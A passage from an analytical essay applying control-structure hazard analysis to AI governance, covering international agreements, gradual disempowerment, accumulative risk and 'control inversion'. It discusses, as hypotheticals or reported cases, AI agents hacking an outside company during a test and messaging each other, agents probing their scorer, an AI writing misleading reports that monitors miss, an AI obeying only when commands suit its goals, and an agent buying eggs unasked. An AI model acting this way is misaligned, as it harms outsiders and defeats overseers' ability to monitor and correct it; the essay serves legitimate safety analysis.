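So states that care enough about the future can keep the agreement without anyone above them. If it takes *k* years for the other state to notice and respond, the cheater gets 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ ½

With δ = 0.8, the agreement survives a delay of three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not of four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Verification therefore matters as much to equals as to a regulator. AI would be a bad subject for such an agreement if a government thinks a single year's lead will settle the contest for good, because the prospect of losing points afterwards won't deter it.

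The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for international aviation, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and a state that can't meet a standard may notify ICAO that its own rules differ. Verification comes partly from ICAO's audits of how well each state supervises its own aviation, and partly from accident investigations, which states often conduct together. The inquiry into the Überlingen mid-air collision followed ICAO's standards, and representatives from Bahrain, Russia, Switzerland and the United States took part, although several of these states could expect criticism of their own airlines or controllers.

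Enforcement of ICAO's standards comes mostly from other states. The United States assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to those standards, and restricts services by airlines from countries that fall short. The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines. Airlines can therefore lose some valuable routes if their government neglects safety. ICAO's members penalize one another by refusing access, as Internet service providers do.

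This is good evidence that agreements between equals can include detailed safety constraints, even expensive ones, but weaker evidence that they could restrain an AI race. An airline that flies abroad needs other countries' airports, whereas a state that develops AI for its own use may need little from its rivals. Advanced computer chips are probably the nearest equivalent to landing rights. The United States already restricts China's access to them, but VOA describes the aim as keeping an American technological advantage. China can't get these restrictions lifted by meeting a safety standard, so they give it no reason to meet one.

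Verification would be harder for AI too. Foreign inspectors can examine an airliner when it lands, but a government can keep them out of the data centre where it trains a model. And the international aviation convention covers only civil aircraft, while much of the AI that rival states worry about would be military.

An agreement on AI might also have to start with commercial models that companies want to sell abroad. Governments could, for instance, refuse to let any model run an essential service unless its developer's home country had checked that people could withdraw the model safely. A foreign developer of the electricity agent would then have to meet that requirement or lose customers. This kind of pressure wouldn't affect a secret military project, because it has no foreign customers to lose.

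## Whether a control structure holds when AI systems act on their controllers

Analysts of social systems already know that pressure can go up a control structure while orders go down. An aircraft manufacturer has influence over the agency that certifies its airliners, and Merck's marketing influenced the doctors whose job was to weigh the risks of Vioxx. In those cases people applied the pressure, and the airliner itself had no influence over the agency. In a control structure for AI, the system being controlled might also put pressure on its controllers.

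Suppose the grid authority in the electricity example asks an AI model to summarise how much the power companies depend on that model. The authority still formally controls the model, but the model now writes the feedback that the authority uses to decide whether to restrict it. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process within one system.

Nested analysis assumes that authority runs downward and that the boundary will still be in the right place when someone uses the analysis months or years later. Several well-known arguments about losing control of AI imply that at least one of these assumptions is false.

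### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. In the paper's view, economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately act to influence them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more because these institutions can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly sell to people who earn money by working. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it reasons to educate them and not to antagonise them too much. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders.

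If AI takes over most of this work, those reasons weaken, even if elections continue. A state funded by taxes on AI companies loses less by ignoring its citizens. Automated police might stop protests before the protests put pressure on the government, and AI might draft laws too complex for citizens to challenge without their own AI.

Leveson's general control structure has legislatures at the top, but in a democracy voters control the legislature. A vote is a control action, and on this account it loses force as politicians rely on AI to advise them and to carry out the law. The state's dependence on its workers also restrains the government, but nobody chooses it for that purpose, so it isn't a control action in Leveson's sense. An analyst who records only controllers and their actions would leave it off the diagram and wouldn't notice when it disappeared. This makes it a harder problem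 for hazard analysis than a weak regulator, which would still appear on the diagram.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution will reliably correct another. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes the AI companies to support them. This addresses the economic hazard but creates a political one, because households now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. An analyst could handle this as engineers handle the conflicting constraints on train doors, by listing both hazards and looking for a design that prevents both. But she would first have to think of the political hazard, and a ministry analysing household incomes might miss it.

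All of this can happen without anyone plotting it, because companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway has had a large oil income for decades and is still a democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, so institutions that are already strong may survive when the state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. We don't know whether they would survive the loss of nearly all of it, because that has not happened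 in any country.

### Small harms that nobody adds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's 2040 scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have been getting worse for years when a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

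Her argument can be put as simple arithmetic, with invented numbers. Let R₀ be the largest shock a healthy society can absorb, and let each disruption *i* reduce this by dᵢ. After *n* disruptions, it can absorb

R = R₀ − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

and a shock S leads to collapse if S > R. If R₀ is 10 and ten disruptions take away 0.7 each, R falls to 3. A shock of 4, which the society would once have survived easily, is now a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's account is less tidy than this, because societies can partly recover between disruptions, and disruptions can amplify one another.

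In this account, the feedback part of the control loop fails. The bodies responsible for elections, device security and employment may each see a problem that looks tolerable, and none of them has a process model of R. The five power companies in the electricity example had a similar difficulty with their drills, but there the grid authority could add up gigawatts, whereas unemployment and distrust have no common unit.

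Kasirzadeh expects each disruption to leave society less able to correct the next, so the controllers would also get worse at their jobs as the damage accumulates. An analysis done before much damage had occurred would overestimate what the same ministries could do later, even if the diagram of the control structure stayed the same.

She considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that the complexity is real and a simpler model would only hide it, and she suggests monitoring for critical thresholds and early signs of instability. She proposes sector-specific oversight bodies that share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for systemic risk, and central oversight of advanced AI development. This arrangement is close to nested analysis. Her reply only partly answers the objection, because she doesn't set the thresholds and acknowledges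 that the monitoring still needs much development.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control falls downstream of the developer, because the loss has no single responsible agent and no defining event. That work includes managing how AI enters society and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs. A system boundary around the developer would put both tasks in the environment, outside the analyzed system.

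Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both gradual scenarios leave out the people who would object. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and depict a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". People act on how they interpret a technology as well as on what it does, and they can form movements and demand laws. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance only prompts governments to watch them more closely. But Jedlička is right that resistance mostly fails in these accounts, and neither shows that it must fail.

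Jedlička expects that fear of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture, perhaps before the AI arrives. He supports this mostly with historical analogies, which he uses to suggest possibilities rather than to predict. If he is right, an analyst would have to include public opposition both as a possible safeguard and as a possible cause of harm.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute challenges downward authority more directly in *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* (2025). He argues that people couldn't control superintelligent AI and that it would absorb power from them instead of granting them power. Barrett and colleagues describe this "control inversion" as the AI coming to control its human controllers.

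Aguirre's definition of meaningful human control has five parts, and most of them correspond to something in Leveson's loop:

- people can understand the system, which they need for an accurate process model;
- they can change its goals;
- they can set limits on its behaviour, much like safety constraints;
- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, the equivalent of ten ordinary working weeks. Explaining the analogy in *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) says that even loyal staff find well-meaning ways to work around her because they can't wait for her decisions, and the company gradually comes to run itself.

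The link that fails here is timing. Let *s* be how many times faster the process runs than its controller, *d* the time the controller takes to notice a hazard and act, and *T* the time, by the process's own clock, before the hazard becomes a loss. The controller can prevent the loss only if

s × d < T

With *s* = 50, the process runs through 25 hours of its own time while a controller takes half an hour to act. If the loss follows after 10 of those hours, she has to act within 12 minutes. STPA already covers control actions that come too late, and Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to deal with when people supervise much faster AI.

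Engineers can change both sides of the inequality. An automatic stop reduces *d*, and giving the AI fewer permissions can increase *T* because serious damage then takes longer. So a difference in speed doesn't by itself make control impossible.

Aguirre also argues that controlling a superintelligence would be a contest against something faster and more strategic than its controllers, and that they would lose whatever limits they had first placed on it. He expects competition to push developers to delegate more and check less. He allows that control might be possible if engineers built systems whose safety they could formally verify and expanded their capabilities slowly, but this would require developers to reverse nearly all of their current priorities.

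Barrett and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same comparison. Analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more intelligent than she is. If a hierarchy can control such a workforce, perhaps it can control some advanced AI. But Barrett and colleagues add that AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it pursues an objective, and how widely it can deceive.

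An ordinary executive also has advantages that an AI's controllers may lack. Her employees think at about her speed, most of them want to keep their jobs, and some will report colleagues who break the rules. Which version of the analogy fits better depends on whether AI systems would similarly keep one another in check. Neither argument establishes that they would, and Barrett and colleagues accept that there can be no evidence yet about how their framework would perform on superintelligence.

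### A test that reaches outsiders

AI agents could invalidate a system boundary on a much smaller scale. In an invented example, a developer is testing its agents' hacking abilities when they break into the computers of a company that stores data for other firms. The storage company notices and announces the break-in, but the developer takes several days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

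Suppose also that the developer meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages during the test.

| What mattered | Who held it | Boundary that encloses it |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the agents | The developer | The developer |
| The power to stop the agents | The developer | The developer |
| Communication among the agents | The agents in the test | The whole test, not a single agent |
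| The damage and the first public disclosure | The storage company | The developer together with outsiders whom its tests could harm |

A boundary around the developer works fairly well here because it encloses both the cause and the means of stopping it, but the damage happened outside it. An analysis that listed only the developer's own losses, as Carlucci and colleagues recommend, would treat the break-in mainly as a threat to the developer's reputation or legal standing. The delay also matters, because a developer can't use its authority over its agents if it doesn't know they are responsible. A sector-level analysis might therefore require a quick way for victims to alert every developer whose agents could be involved.

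The boundary also moves in this example. Someone analysing the test would have counted the storage company's computers as part of the environment until the agents reached them. The agents' messages linked parts of the process that the designers had meant to keep separate. Agents might also try to learn how the test's scorer works. The scorer is part of the feedback a developer uses to learn what its agents can do, so the controlled process would then be interfering with its own sensor.

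Testing can create a sector-level hazard too. If several developers hire the same outside company to test their models, a mistake in that company's test environment could expose outsiders to all of those models. Each developer's analysis might include the tester, but none would show that its rivals used the same one. Only a controller with a view of the whole sector would notice the shared dependence.

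Such a break-in would be far smaller than the catastrophes in dispute. The developer could stop its agents once it identified them, and no country would lose an essential service. A developer could be wrong for several days about where its system ends without society permanently losing control.

Real but more ordinary failures also point to a wider boundary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines cases in which AI products did things their users didn't want. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. They used another device or went through an administrator, and in one case the police entered an apartment. An analysis of only the user and the agent would have missed the controls that worked. This is encouraging for nested analysis, since help came from further up or further out, but it would be less so in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe,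 where AI might also run the administrator's office and the police.

### Redrawing the loop

Hazard analysts could reply by treating the AI as a controller too. They can give it its own box in the diagram, with a process model, goals and arrows to the people it influences, and ask how its actions could be unsafe. If a model advises a regulator, analysts can ask what happens when the advice is late, wrong or slanted, as they would for a human adviser. Barrett and colleagues already include a scenario in which an AI obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

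This makes the diagram more accurate, but it doesn't restore anyone's authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. A corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome. It might do so because it values those limits, but making an AI value them is the unsolved problem of alignment. It might also reason that it benefits from keeping people's trust. Either way, the human would control the AI only as long as the AI chose to allow it, and the diagram would show this with the same arrow it uses for control that the human can enforce.

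The paper also warns against giving a more capable AI a governing role above human institutions. The Roman dictatorship and modern emergency powers are among the more successful attempts to limit such authority, but even they tended to expand when the conditions restraining them weakened. A superintelligent AI could displace the institutions below it just by doing their work better, on one problem after another.

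Analysts can also revisit their work after each change. Barrett and colleagues say one cause of inadequate control is a way of choosing control actions that was adequate at first but no longer suits the process. A new model, permission or customer could each be a reason to look again. This works when somebody knows about the change and has time to respond. Gradual change is harder to handle because the old analysis may not stop being true on any particular day.

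The STPA Handbook addresses this in its chapter on leading indicators. Every analysis rests on assumptions, so analysts should write them down and choose signs, called assumption-based leading indicators, that would show when one is failing. Suppose a grid authority assumes that its spare staff can take over 12 GW of load from a failed model. Regular drills would test that assumption. The Handbook also distinguishes shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, such as paying staff to practise, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as deciding in advance which customers lose power first. The authority could add a signpost, an event that triggers a review of the controls, such as another company asking to adopt the same model.

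This is the most useful of the replies, because it can bring the state's dependence on its citizens back into the analysis. An analyst can't draw that dependence as a control action, but she can write "the government needs its citizens' work and taxes" as an assumption and watch whether it stays true. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures that would serve as indicators:

- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital;
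- the fraction of large companies' major decisions that AI systems mainly make;
- the proportion of widely consumed content that people create;
- the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

They leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Without a threshold, a government could watch a figure rise for twenty years and never know when to act. It would also still need the power to act by then, and warning only the citizens would do little good once they had lost their influence.

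Monitoring becomes much weaker if the AI works against it. Suppose two monitors each miss one misleading report in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same report one time in a hundred. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as one in ten. And if the AI that writes the reports can learn which kind the monitors miss, it could write only that kind, and the monitors could miss nearly all of its misleading reports. Separate monitors, random inspections and feedback that doesn't pass through any AI would help, but no drill or spot check can prove that an AI will behave the same way when the stakes are higher.

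Limits set in advance on what an AI can do depend less on catching it in time. When someone asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that an agent able only to report would have returned a list. The paper also notes that mistakes can be undone only if designers restrict the agent to operations that preserve whatever is needed to reverse them. Such limits work against a confused agent, and also against a hostile one unless it gets around them.

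People also need to be able to use the controls they still have. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation can keep the authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to continue an essential service without it. The paper suggests bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures. All three are easier to arrange before anyone depends on the AI, and a government that has lost much of its influence might be unable to arrange them.

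There may be AI systems for which no control structure would be good enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that modelling one could still be worthwhile, because it might show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it. This would prevent a catastrophe only if the designers reached that conclusion before building the system and somebody had the authority to stop a rival who disagreed.
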